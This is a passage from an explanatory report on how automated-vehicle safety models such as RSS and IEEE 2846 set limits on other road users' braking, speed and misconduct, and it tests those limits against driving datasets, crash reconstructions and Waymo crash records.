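The standard applies to the ego vehicle and has only an indirect bearing on what a developer should assume about other road users. The vehicle must be ready for whatever a competent and careful driver would be ready for. The British draft requires vehicles to predict hazards but does not specify what levels of braking and speeding they must predict. One of its principles is that human-driver data used in a safety case should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. That makes sense for judging the ego vehicle, but it could mislead a developer who used the same data to set limits for other road users, because the data would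 leave out drivers who exceed those limits.

### Who sets the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because these values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. They would allow different values for robotic cars, which respond faster and can brake more effectively, and for wet, icy or snowy roads. They also want the discussion with regulators to begin early.

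Regulators have set only a few numerical values for foreseeable behavior. In January 2022, IEEE found only two precedents for behavioral assumptions in regulation. One was the German limit of 10 m/s² for braking by vehicles in front. The other was in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency maneuver. This second rule concerns the ego vehicle's own braking, so it is of little use for setting assumptions about other drivers.

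Regulation 157 also uses mathematical models of a driver to separate motorway scenarios in which the automated system must avoid a crash from those in which a crash is not preventable, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains. In one of these models, according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the simulated driver has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and assumes that the other car brakes at no more than 7 m/s².

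The German and UN figures serve different purposes, since one is a permission for real vehicles and the other is part of a standard for judging them. But the difference matters, because going from 7 to 10 m/s² in the RSS formula adds 19 meters to the following distance at 30 m/s.

The new UN regulation is unlikely to settle such differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation's drafters rely more on manufacturers' safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests.

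In IEEE 2846-2022, only the scenarios and the minimum list of assumptions are binding. Certad and colleagues explain that the working group drew up the list by considering whether each property of a road user's motion could bring that person closer to the ego vehicle. The rest of the standard is advisory. It describes features common to safety models, such as allowing for human violations of traffic rules and for regional differences, and suggests ways to check a model, from formal proof to road tests, without setting pass or fail criteria.

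The research literature gives developers a wide range of values. A companion IEEE review of 30 technical documents lists a maximum pedestrian walking speed of 1.8 m/s from a laboratory study and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across the road at an intersection, which is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters. In 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian covers 2.7 meters at the first speed and 18.6 meters at the second. With the higher limit, the ego vehicle would have to brake for people standing well back from the curb.

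IEEE's stated scope for the amendment, 2846a-2025, keeps the same division of labor. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice that IEEE (2025) published in April, comes closer to supplying the missing values. It offers ways to determine which assumptions apply, update them as a scenario unfolds and identify reasonable values. Developers can validate their choices by checking the safety model's output against performance objectives. This is sensible engineering, but it brings back the third sense of "foreseeable". If smooth traffic flow is among the objectives, a developer may choose a limit because the car drives well with it, even if real drivers exceed it fairly often.

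For the most part, developers set the values. In its overview, IEEE describes 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. The framework identifies where developers need a value, and whoever chooses that value decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Do fixed limits bury the problem?

Koopman and colleagues object to choosing a limit that holds nearly always and then proving theorems as though it always held. They write that bounding values at "worst" cases that are only probably true "simply buries the problem." In their discussion of braking, they note that owners fit stronger brakes and grippier tires, and that even low tire pressure or a strong leg can make a car stop faster. Any limit on braking therefore holds only with some probability.

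Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving. Suppose that one in every hundred violations of the braking limit leads to a death. Even if nothing else ever goes wrong, violations must then be rarer than one in ten million hours. The proof cannot show whether they are, so engineers would still need traffic data. They would need less than without the proof, because they would be checking for one event in ten million hours rather than one in a billion. And because the data describe other drivers, engineers would not have to collect them again after a software change unless it affected how others behave.

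More cautious limits do not solve this. Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances for two cars at 25 m/s. If both can brake at 1 g or more, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 49 meters. If the front car can brake that hard but the ego vehicle is on ice, the gap must be 727 meters, which nobody would accept on a dry road. Similarly, if a car treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out, the result would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". The researchers would instead divide driving conditions into many narrow segments, each with its own limits and its own proof, and treat the choice of segment as the uncertain part. They admit that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere.

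In defense of RSS, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that human drivers also make assumptions about other vehicles all the time. IEEE adds that formal models bring transparency, because engineers can verify them. The braking figures above support this point. Unlike the assumptions in a human driver's head, they are open to anyone, who can see that one rule uses 7 m/s² and another 10, work out that the difference amounts to 19 meters, and argue about which is right.

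The reply is a good defense of making assumptions and writing them down, but it does not show that any particular value is correct. It also leaves out people's ability to adjust their expectations to what they see. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street expects a child to follow, while a fixed limit stays the same unless a designer has accounted for the ball. Written assumptions can also be inspected only by people who have access to them. Under the UN guidance proposal, manufacturers would explain how they apply the driver standard, but the IEEE scope statements mention no duty for developers to publish the values they choose.

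## How often does ordinary traffic exceed the assumed limits?

Many times an hour, drivers in everyday traffic come closer to the car ahead than RSS allows, but braking harder than 8 m/s² appears to be so rare that most recordings are too short to measure how often it happens. These findings come from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic made from drones, roadside cameras or instrumented cars.

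### Following too closely

In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) analyzed Waymo's open motion dataset, which holds 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each from six American cities. They measured how well drivers kept the three-second rule, which is to stay at least three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. A driver's score is the actual gap divided by the three-second gap, capped at 1 and averaged over a scene. Across 14,317,443 scores, just over half of the drivers kept the rule strictly, almost 80% scored at least 0.75, and the average was 0.867.

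The true share of compliant followers is lower than this, because a driver with nobody ahead also scores 1. However, some apparent violations are detection errors. The researchers examined a small cluster of scores near zero and found mostly scenes in which the outlines of two detected vehicles overlapped.

The three-second rule is also much stricter than RSS. At 50 km/h it requires 42 meters, while RSS requires about 14, a third as much, with the values from the earlier braking example (a response time of 0.5 s, then braking at 6 m/s² behind a car that brakes at up to 8 m/s²). Bogdoll and colleagues found hardly any scores below 0.4, so most of the city drivers who broke the three-second rule probably still kept the RSS distance, although an average over a scene can hide a brief lapse.

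Highway drivers do worse. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) presents drone video from six sites on German highways near Cologne, covering 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 km and 447 hours of driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the RSS distances to the cars in this dataset, assuming that the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² and the rear car at 6 m/s² after 0.6 s. At 100 km/h this gives a gap of about 48 meters, close to the German rule of thumb that the distance in meters should be half the speed in km/h.

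At some point, 99,656 pairs of cars were closer than RSS allows. The count may include each pair twice, because the test gives the same result for the two cars in either order, but even half the count is more than 100 pairs per hour of driving. Many of these cars were already too close when they came into view. In 32,398 cases the gap went from safe to dangerous during the recording, and in 28,881 of those it stayed dangerous for at least 0.6 seconds.

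Similar behavior appears in a much larger American sample. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, processed 34.4 million miles of driving from SHRP 2, a study that recorded more than 3,400 volunteers in their own cars from 2010 to 2013. On roads with a 65 mph limit, drivers aged 16 to 19 were less than one second behind the vehicle ahead for 25% of the miles they drove with a vehicle in front. For drivers aged 65 to 69, the figure was 11%. With the values from the braking example, RSS requires a gap of nearly 1.3 seconds at 65 mph. The younger drivers' gap was under 1.25 seconds for 37% of their miles behind another vehicle, and the older drivers' for 20%, although some of those miles were probably in slower traffic, where RSS has a shorter minimum gap.

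RSS assumes that the driver behind the ego vehicle leaves enough room to stop, and that the car ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. On a busy highway, tailgating often makes both assumptions false. Tailgating does not affect the car-following theorem, which depends only on how hard the car ahead brakes and whether it reverses.

Another structural assumption is that drivers obey the speed limit, but they often exceed it, usually by a moderate amount. In the Waymo data, Bogdoll and colleagues found that drivers kept strictly to the limit in more than 60% of 4.4 million scores, and very few exceeded it by more than a third. The teenage drivers in SHRP 2 sped more often, driving more than three quarters of their miles on 65 mph roads at up to 15 mph over the limit. A model that multiplied the limit by 1.2 would allow for 78 mph on these roads, where about 5% of the teenagers'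 miles were driven at between 77.5 and 80 mph.

### Hard braking

Certad and colleagues extracted values for the IEEE 2846 limits from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. For each maximum, they took the largest value in the recording. The table gives some of the results, with the number of cases in parentheses.

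| Limit | Cars and other vehicles | Motorcyclists | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, when ahead of the ego vehicle | 2.01 m/s² (328) | 1.94 m/s² (17) | 2.46 m/s² (132) | 0.95 m/s² (3) |
| Acceleration, when behind the ego vehicle | 2.66 m/s² (352) | 2.15 m/s² (20) | 1.79 m/s² (130) | 0.90 m/s² (2) |
| Sideways acceleration, when alongside | 1.18 m/s² (2,832) | 0.84 m/s² (92) | 0.42 m/s² (73) | 0.59 m/s² (4,416) |
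| Speed, when crossing away from a crosswalk | – | – | 13.1 m/s (173) | 8.2 m/s (1,464) |

Using these values in a safety model would be dangerous. If the car ahead could brake at no more than 2.01 m/s², the corrected distance formula would let an ego vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² follow it at 50 km/h with a gap of one meter. The minimum braking of a vehicle behind the ego vehicle was 0.0001 m/s², and at that rate a driver would need almost 1,000 km to stop from 50 km/h. The drivers in the video braked gently because nothing required more, but the assumption in a safety model is about how hard they would brake in an emergency.

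A maximum also depends on a single case, so one tracking error can determine it. Even without errors, the next recording may well exceed it. If 329 braking events come from the same kind of traffic, each is equally likely to be the hardest, so the last has a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding the first 328. Only three pedestrians were recorded walking ahead of a car, so a fourth would have a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding the limit they set. Certad and colleagues warn that the pedestrian figures may not be representative.

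Larger samples contain harder braking, but still well below the usual RSS limit. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) derives maximum braking values of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks from highD. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in American cities, to build tests for automated vehicles, which they graded by how hard human drivers brake when another car cuts in. Only 1% of drivers brake harder than 4.41 m/s².

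### What 447 hours without a violation can show

If 4.4 m/s² really is the hardest braking by any car in highD, the dataset contains no violation of the 8 m/s² limit. This is only weak evidence that the limit is safe, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that violations occur independently of each other, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. If the rate is high, a clean record is unlikely. The rate at which its probability falls to 5% is

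$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after $T$ hours without an event, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above $3/T$.

For highD, the upper bound of $3/447$ is one violation per 149 hours, or per 15,000 km. The data are evidence against any higher rate but are compatible with lower ones. If drivers exceeded the limit once every 500 hours, a recording of this length would have a 41% chance of containing no violation. A single violation would have raised the upper bound to one per 94 hours.

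In the earlier example, where one violation in a hundred leads to a death, violations had to be rarer than one in ten million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30 million hours without a violation, or about 67,000 times as much driving as highD contains. Even if no driver in SHRP 2 had ever exceeded the assumed limit in 34.4 million miles, that would rule out only rates above one violation per 11.5 million miles. At an average speed of 30 mph, this is one per 380,000 hours, which is still 26 times the required rate.

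The calculation also gives highD too much weight, because it treats the 447 hours as a random sample of driving. Krajewski and colleagues flew their drone only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in sunny, windless weather, and half of the vehicles were in view for less than 13.6 seconds. The bound of one in 149 hours therefore applies only to daytime traffic in good weather on roads like these six. More filming under the same conditions would not extend it to rain, ice or Saturday nights. The researchers also smoothed the recorded movements to remove noise, which may have flattened some brief peaks in braking.

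### Setting the limit at a percentile

Since no recording reveals the true maximum, a developer may set the limit at a high percentile of the observed behavior. If the limit is the 99th percentile of braking events, one event in a hundred exceeds it, so how often traffic exceeds the limit depends on how often braking events occur.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses 63 hours of data from twenty experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times on urban roads, rural roads and highways. The vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. If the assumed limit covered 99% of slowdowns, an automated vehicle on these roads would meet one that exceeded the limit about every five hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would meet about 2,000 a day. To reduce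 the rate to one violation per ten million hours of driving, the limit would have to cover all but one in 206 million slowdowns.

Most of these violations would be harmless, because braking at the 99th percentile of everyday slowdowns is still mild. But the proof does not cover them, so a developer who relies on a percentile needs a separate argument for the remaining 1%.

A percentile also means little unless the developer states what it is a percentile of. The value differs depending on whether it is calculated over braking events, drivers, miles or moments in time. For example, harsh braking takes up 0.12% of the time samples in the recorded highway traffic that *How corner is a corner case?* (2026) uses for comparison. That is about four seconds per hour, which could be one long braking event or several short ones.

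De Gelder and Op den Camp avoid this ambiguity by starting from a rate per hour. They define a scenario as reasonably foreseeable if people encounter it more often than a chosen threshold, and then calculate the braking that corresponds to that threshold in two ways. The first places a small bell curve around each observation and adds the curves together, which needs no assumption about the overall shape of the distribution. The second fits a standard curve for extreme values to only the hardest tenth of the slowdowns. Both methods estimate average braking over a whole slowdown.

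| Threshold | Sum of bell curves | Extreme-value curve |
|---|---|---|
| One event per 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| One event per 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

The methods' estimates differ more for rarer events, and 63 hours of data is too little to determine which is right for an event that happens once in 100 hours. The difference matters for RSS because its limit applies to peak deceleration, not the average. De Gelder and Op den Camp model the speed as falling along a sine curve. If the braking starts and ends smoothly, peak deceleration is then about 1.57 times the average. The two estimates of the peak for one event per 100 hours are therefore 8.5 and 5.3 m/s², on either side of the 8 m/s² limit. Depending on the statistical method, one could conclude from the same recordings that drivers exceed the limit more than once every 100 hours or much less often.

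Extending the fitted extreme-value curve to one event in ten million hours gives an average braking deceleration of about 10.8 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. For events that rare, the limit depends on what cars can physically do rather than on the statistics of everyday driving.

Liu and colleagues use percentiles to focus their tests on extreme cases, which a percentile limit in a model would exclude. They classify a cut-in as high-risk if avoiding a collision would take harder braking than 99% of human drivers use, and they sample such cases more densely than easier ones. They leave out cases that need only gentle braking and those that would require harder braking than humans have been able to achieve.

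### How hard can the car ahead brake?

On a flat road, tire grip limits a car's braking to $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between its tires and the road. Liu and colleagues use a physical limit of 7.06 m/s² for dry roads, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.72. That value would keep every car within an 8 m/s² braking limit, but Koopman and colleagues point out that the coefficient can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot assume a maximum without also restricting which tires people fit.

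The road changes the ceiling too. On an uphill slope of angle $\theta$, gravity helps the brakes, and the maximum becomes

$$g\,(\mu\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car can brake at 7.8 m/s² on the flat and 8.4 m/s² on a 6% climb. An ordinary car can therefore exceed the 8 m/s² limit on a hill, while an ego vehicle still on the flat can brake at only 7.8 m/s². Koopman and colleagues add that two cars on the same stretch of road may have different grip. For example, the car ahead may brake hard where other tires have cleared the snow, while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, is on ice.

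The ego vehicle cannot see most of this, and even if it recognizes the model of the car ahead, it cannot tell whether the owner has modified the car. Car makers could cap the braking of new cars so that they cannot exceed the assumed limit. However, Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a cap would lengthen stopping distances and cause more crashes of other kinds, such as single-car crashes.

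Their calculations also show how much extra room is needed when the maximum braking of the car ahead is unknown. Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 m/s and the ego vehicle can guarantee braking at 0.6 g. It needs a gap of 19 meters if the car ahead cannot exceed 0.6 g, 27 meters if that car's maximum is 0.7 g, and 41 meters if it is 1 g. If the car ahead may exceed 1 g by an unknown amount, the gap is 72 meters, the same as if that car could stop instantly.

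## What happens when the other driver is drunk, erratic or breaking the law?

A driver who runs a red light or travels on the wrong side of the road breaks a structural assumption, drunk or sober. RSS describes only motion, so it does not represent drunkenness itself. Alcohol matters through its effects on driving, such as a late response, weak braking, a drift out of the lane or a missed signal.

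| Misconduct | Assumption it breaks | What the ego vehicle can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | Others yield when they must | Brake, if it sees the other car early enough |
| Driving the wrong way | Others travel in the proper direction for their lane | Leave the lane, if there is room |
| Crossing the center line | Oncoming drivers keep to their own lanes | Very little if the other car crosses late |
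| Extreme speed | Others stay below an assumed top speed | Wait, or abandon a maneuver that it has just begun |
| Failing to brake behind a stopped car | The driver behind responds in time and brakes hard enough | Almost nothing |

The calculations below assume that the ego vehicle responds within 0.5 seconds, holds its speed until then and brakes at 8 m/s².

### Running a red light

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a green light at 50 km/h while a driver on the cross street, also doing 50 km/h, is about to run the red. That driver could still stop by braking at 6 m/s² until 16 meters from the stop line, so the ego vehicle cannot predict the violation with certainty before then. From there, the other car takes 1.5 seconds to reach the ego vehicle's path if that path lies 5 meters beyond the line. An ego vehicle due there at the same moment is 21 meters away and needs 19 meters to stop,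 so it avoids the crash.

This works only with a clear view. If a building hides the other car until it is 10 meters from the line, the ego vehicle has 15 meters left and hits it at about 29 km/h. Approaching more slowly would help, but a car that slowed for every green light next to a building would hold up traffic.

The third rule of RSS, on right of way, partly anticipates this violation.

### Wrong-way driving and crossing the center line

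When two cars approach each other, their speeds add up. If the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s on a highway and detects a wrong-way driver 200 meters ahead, also doing 30 m/s, they will meet in 3.3 seconds unless one of them brakes. The ego vehicle has just enough time to stop before they meet, but the other car still hits it at 30 m/s.

Steering works better. The ego vehicle needs 2.6 seconds to move 3.5 meters into the next lane if it accelerates and decelerates sideways at 2 m/s². Adding the response time gives 3.1 seconds, which is just quick enough. But the next lane has to be free, and the wrong-way driver must not swerve in the same direction.

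A driver who drifts across the center line of a two-lane road usually leaves less time to react. If both cars are traveling at 25 m/s and are 50 meters apart when the other car crosses, they meet in one second. The ego vehicle takes half a second to respond. In the remaining half second, it can slow by 4 m/s or, accelerating sideways at 3 m/s², move less than 40 centimeters.

### Extreme speed

Speeding is the best documented of these violations. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) cites federal figures for 2020, when speeding in the United States contributed to 308,013 injuries and 11,258 deaths, nearly a third of all traffic deaths.

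An ego vehicle with a clear view can measure an approaching car's speed and wait, so the assumed top speed matters mostly for cars it cannot yet see. In the earlier blind-junction example, the ego vehicle needs five seconds to get clear, and a car doing 100 km/h arrives 3.6 seconds after coming into view. If the car appears more than 1.4 seconds after the ego vehicle sets off, the ego vehicle gets clear in time. If the car appears sooner, an ego vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² has moved less than 2 meters and may still be able to stop before it blocks the lane.

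High speed also makes the other violations worse, because it leaves less time to react and increases the energy of a crash. A car at 100 km/h has four times the kinetic energy of the same car at 50 km/h.

### Failing to brake behind a stopped car

The ego vehicle is stopped at a red light, and a driver approaches from behind at 50 km/h without braking. Once that driver is within 16 meters, braking at 6 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, which is then 1.2 seconds away. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s², it gains about 2 m/s before the other car hits it, which slightly reduces the force of the collision but may push the ego vehicle into cross traffic. If there is a car in front, the ego vehicle cannot move at all.

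The duty to take evasive action does not help here, because the ego vehicle has no legal maneuver available, and the car-following theorem covers only the car ahead.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has tested its software against real cases of misconduct. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) uses records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the company's service area. The researchers reconstructed how the vehicles had moved before impact, then replaced one human driver at a time with the simulated Waymo software. The final set had 72 crashes, all on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less.

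In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move. It avoided every crash, mostly by driving lawfully where the human had not. Thirteen of the 52 drivers had run a red light.

The other 39 simulations are more relevant to behavioral assumptions because the software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The table groups these simulations by what the other road user did.

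| What the other road user did | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned left without priority | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Drove straight across from a stop sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entered the lane from the opposite direction | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Walked or jogged in the road | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycled into the car's path | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
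| Hit the car from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The software had more trouble with drivers turning left than with drivers running red lights. In the four left-turn crashes it could not avoid, it reduced its impact speed from 39–51 mph to 13–35 mph. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best case, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst, where the turning driver was a motorcyclist.

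In one of the two head-on cases, the software braked and let the other car pass in front. In the other, it moved to the right within its lane. When another vehicle approached from behind, the software did much the same as the original human driver, and the same crash occurred.

These results come from the company that makes the software, and the researchers worked from police records. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst outcome, but they reconstructed each crash in only one way. A slightly later swerve by the other driver could have changed the result.

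Five years later, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with a model of an alert, unimpaired human driver in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. The human model avoided ten of the crashes, made five less severe and did not improve one. It removed 84% of the serious-injury risk, while the software removed 93%. A prompt response by an alert driver could therefore have prevented many of these deaths, even though the other driver was breaking the rules. The comparison somewhat overstates the human model's performance, because the model enters each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position and so benefits from the software's earlier caution.

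### Results from driverless taxis

Waymo's crash counts can indicate which violations by other road users a capable automated vehicle can survive. They do not test RSS, because they do not record whether the cars kept the distances and made the proper responses that RSS requires.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

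| Type of crash | Outcome counted | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | Injury | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | Injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Car and pedestrian | Injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Head-on | Airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |

A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covering Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo attributes this largely to how its cars respond to drivers who run red lights.

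Some of the reduction must be simply because Waymo's cars rarely run red lights themselves, but that cannot explain all of it. In a crash between two vehicles, typically one driver starts the conflict and the other responds, so a human driver would have been the one responding in about half of the 404 expected crashes, or 202. A car that never started a conflict but responded no better than a human would still have had about 202 crashes, whereas Waymo's cars had 15. Even if other drivers started all 15, Waymo's cars avoided more than 90% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had when responding. This estimate assumes that Waymo's cars met as many offenders as human drivers do, and it does not separate the effect of careful driving before a conflict from that of quick braking during one.

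The same calculation gives a very different result for rear-end crashes. Half of 169 is about 85, and Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes. If other drivers caused nearly all 88, they ran into the back of Waymo's cars about as often as they run into the back of human-driven ones.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a more favorable figure than Waymo's own. Using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, it counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. The study counts different crashes than Waymo's injury table does and covers an earlier period, so the two results need not match. Both suggest that an automated vehicle can nearly eliminate the rear-end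 crashes it would cause but has much less influence over those that others cause.

Jang (2026) found the same asymmetry across driverless-car operators in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, although Waymo accounts for most of the data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang also found that driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary at the moment of a rear-end impact, which does not support the explanation that they brake abruptly and surprise the people behind them.

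The head-on figures are less encouraging than the simulations. Half of the 13 expected crashes is six or seven, and Waymo's cars had nine. The numbers are too small to show that the cars do worse than human drivers, but they also don't show that the cars can escape oncoming vehicles. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about wrong-way drivers on highways.

### The most serious crashes

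The newsletter Understanding AI has examined the federal reports on every driverless Waymo crash that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It published three reviews of successive periods: *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* and *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

| Period | Serious crashes | Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind |
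|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to February 2025 | 38 | 18 |
| February to August 2025 | 45 | 26 |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | 78 | 48 |
| Total | 161 | 92 |

Hits from behind therefore make up 57% of the serious crashes on real roads, compared with three of the 39 simulations in which the software had to respond to another person's mistake. Waymo stated in its public summary of those simulations, *Replaying real life* (2021), that the software had avoided or softened 100% of crashes "aside from" those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

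The Waymo was stationary in 24 of the 45 crashes in the second period, and in seven more another vehicle hit it from behind while it was moving. In the third period, the misconduct that most formal models focus on was comparatively rare. Three vehicles or bicycles hit a moving Waymo from the side at an intersection, three cars turned left into its path, and four vehicles crossed into its lane from the opposite direction.

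Two other crashes violated one of the car-following theorem's few assumptions, that vehicles don't reverse. In one, an SUV driver cut off a Waymo, backed into it after it stopped, pulled forward and backed into it again. In the other, a pickup truck came loose while being towed and rolled backward into a Waymo waiting at a traffic light.

A car can also provoke dangerous behavior by being too cautious. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeway driving entered US 101 near San Francisco by mistake and stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo itself did not collide with anything. A stationary car satisfies the car-following theorem whether or not it was wise to stop there.

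Understanding AI judged that other people were mostly or entirely at fault in the large majority of crashes, but noted in its first review that it usually had only Waymo's account. Jang had a language model read the operators' written accounts and classify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded areas of damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Judgments of fault that depend on these accounts may therefore be biased in the operators' favor. Counts of hits from behind are less affected because they depend more on where the vehicles touched.

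### Two crashes in Phoenix and one in Tempe

Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported for the television station FOX 10 that a crash on November 16, 2026, involved two Waymo cars and injured three people. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, summarizes the accounts of four local stations. Both Waymos had stopped at an intersection when an oncoming SUV hit one of them. The impact pushed that car into the next lane, where it struck the second Waymo, and it also hit the vehicle behind. The SUV's driver was critically injured. Police suspected speeding but had no estimate of the SUV's speed.

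The SUV driver broke the assumption that oncoming traffic keeps to its own lane and, if the police are right, the assumption about top speed. The first Waymo had another vehicle behind it and the second Waymo beside it, so it was boxed in much like the car on the highway, except that it was stopped at a traffic light.

In another crash in the same city, a moving Waymo had some room to maneuver and avoided a direct frontal impact, though it was still hit. According to a report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety agency, an oncoming vehicle entered the Waymo's lane shortly after midnight one day in December 2025. The Waymo braked and steered to the right, and the other vehicle struck the left side of its rear.

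Hoodline's *Driver Charged with DUI in Tempe Collision Involving Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (2026), which relays local television reports, describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, allegedly caused by drunk driving. It reports that a sedan ran a red light at about 4 a.m. on January 18, 2026, in a collision that also involved two Waymos, one of them waiting at a red light with a passenger inside. Police arrested the sedan's 20-year-old driver on charges including aggravated drunk driving. Another driver had life-threatening injuries, while the Waymo passenger was unharmed. For a formal model, the relevant facts are the red light and the sedan's path, because the waiting Waymo would have had the same options if a sober driver had made the same movements.

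### Searching for damaging behavior

Crash reports contain only misconduct that has already happened. Researchers also run programs that search simulations for behavior that would cause an automated vehicle to crash.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A program controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to find the most likely sequences of events that end in a collision. The researchers then use RSS to classify the car's behavior at each moment as proper or improper.

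Most of the collisions were not the car's fault. In one, the car braked hard and its behavior was proper under RSS at every step, but the pedestrian still walked into its front corner. In another, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past.

The researchers considered such collisions unhelpful to engineers, so they changed the reward to count only those in which the car had behaved improperly. The search then found a more useful failure, in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. In most of the new collisions, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the simulation.

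However, Corso and colleagues defined "proper" using only the RSS rules on lengthwise and sideways distance, without the duty to take evasive action. The car might have avoided some of the collisions they classified as proper by swerving or braking earlier. Engineers who discard every collision classified this way could miss ways to make the car safer.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* tests whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash. The method replays each simulated collision with the offending car's movements unchanged, but replaces the ego vehicle with a reference driver. If the reference driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable. The researchers used three reference drivers: a model from UN Regulation 157, a Japanese model and RSS. They compared their search program, CARS, with three others on city traffic.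 The table gives the share of each program's collisions that each reference driver could prevent.

| Search program | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

No single reference driver could have avoided even one in ten of STRIVE's collisions, so a developer who only counted the collisions would learn little about the ego vehicle's faults. A much larger share of CARS's collisions were preventable because its designers built it to find such collisions. For the same reason, its results do not show what share of real misconduct is survivable.

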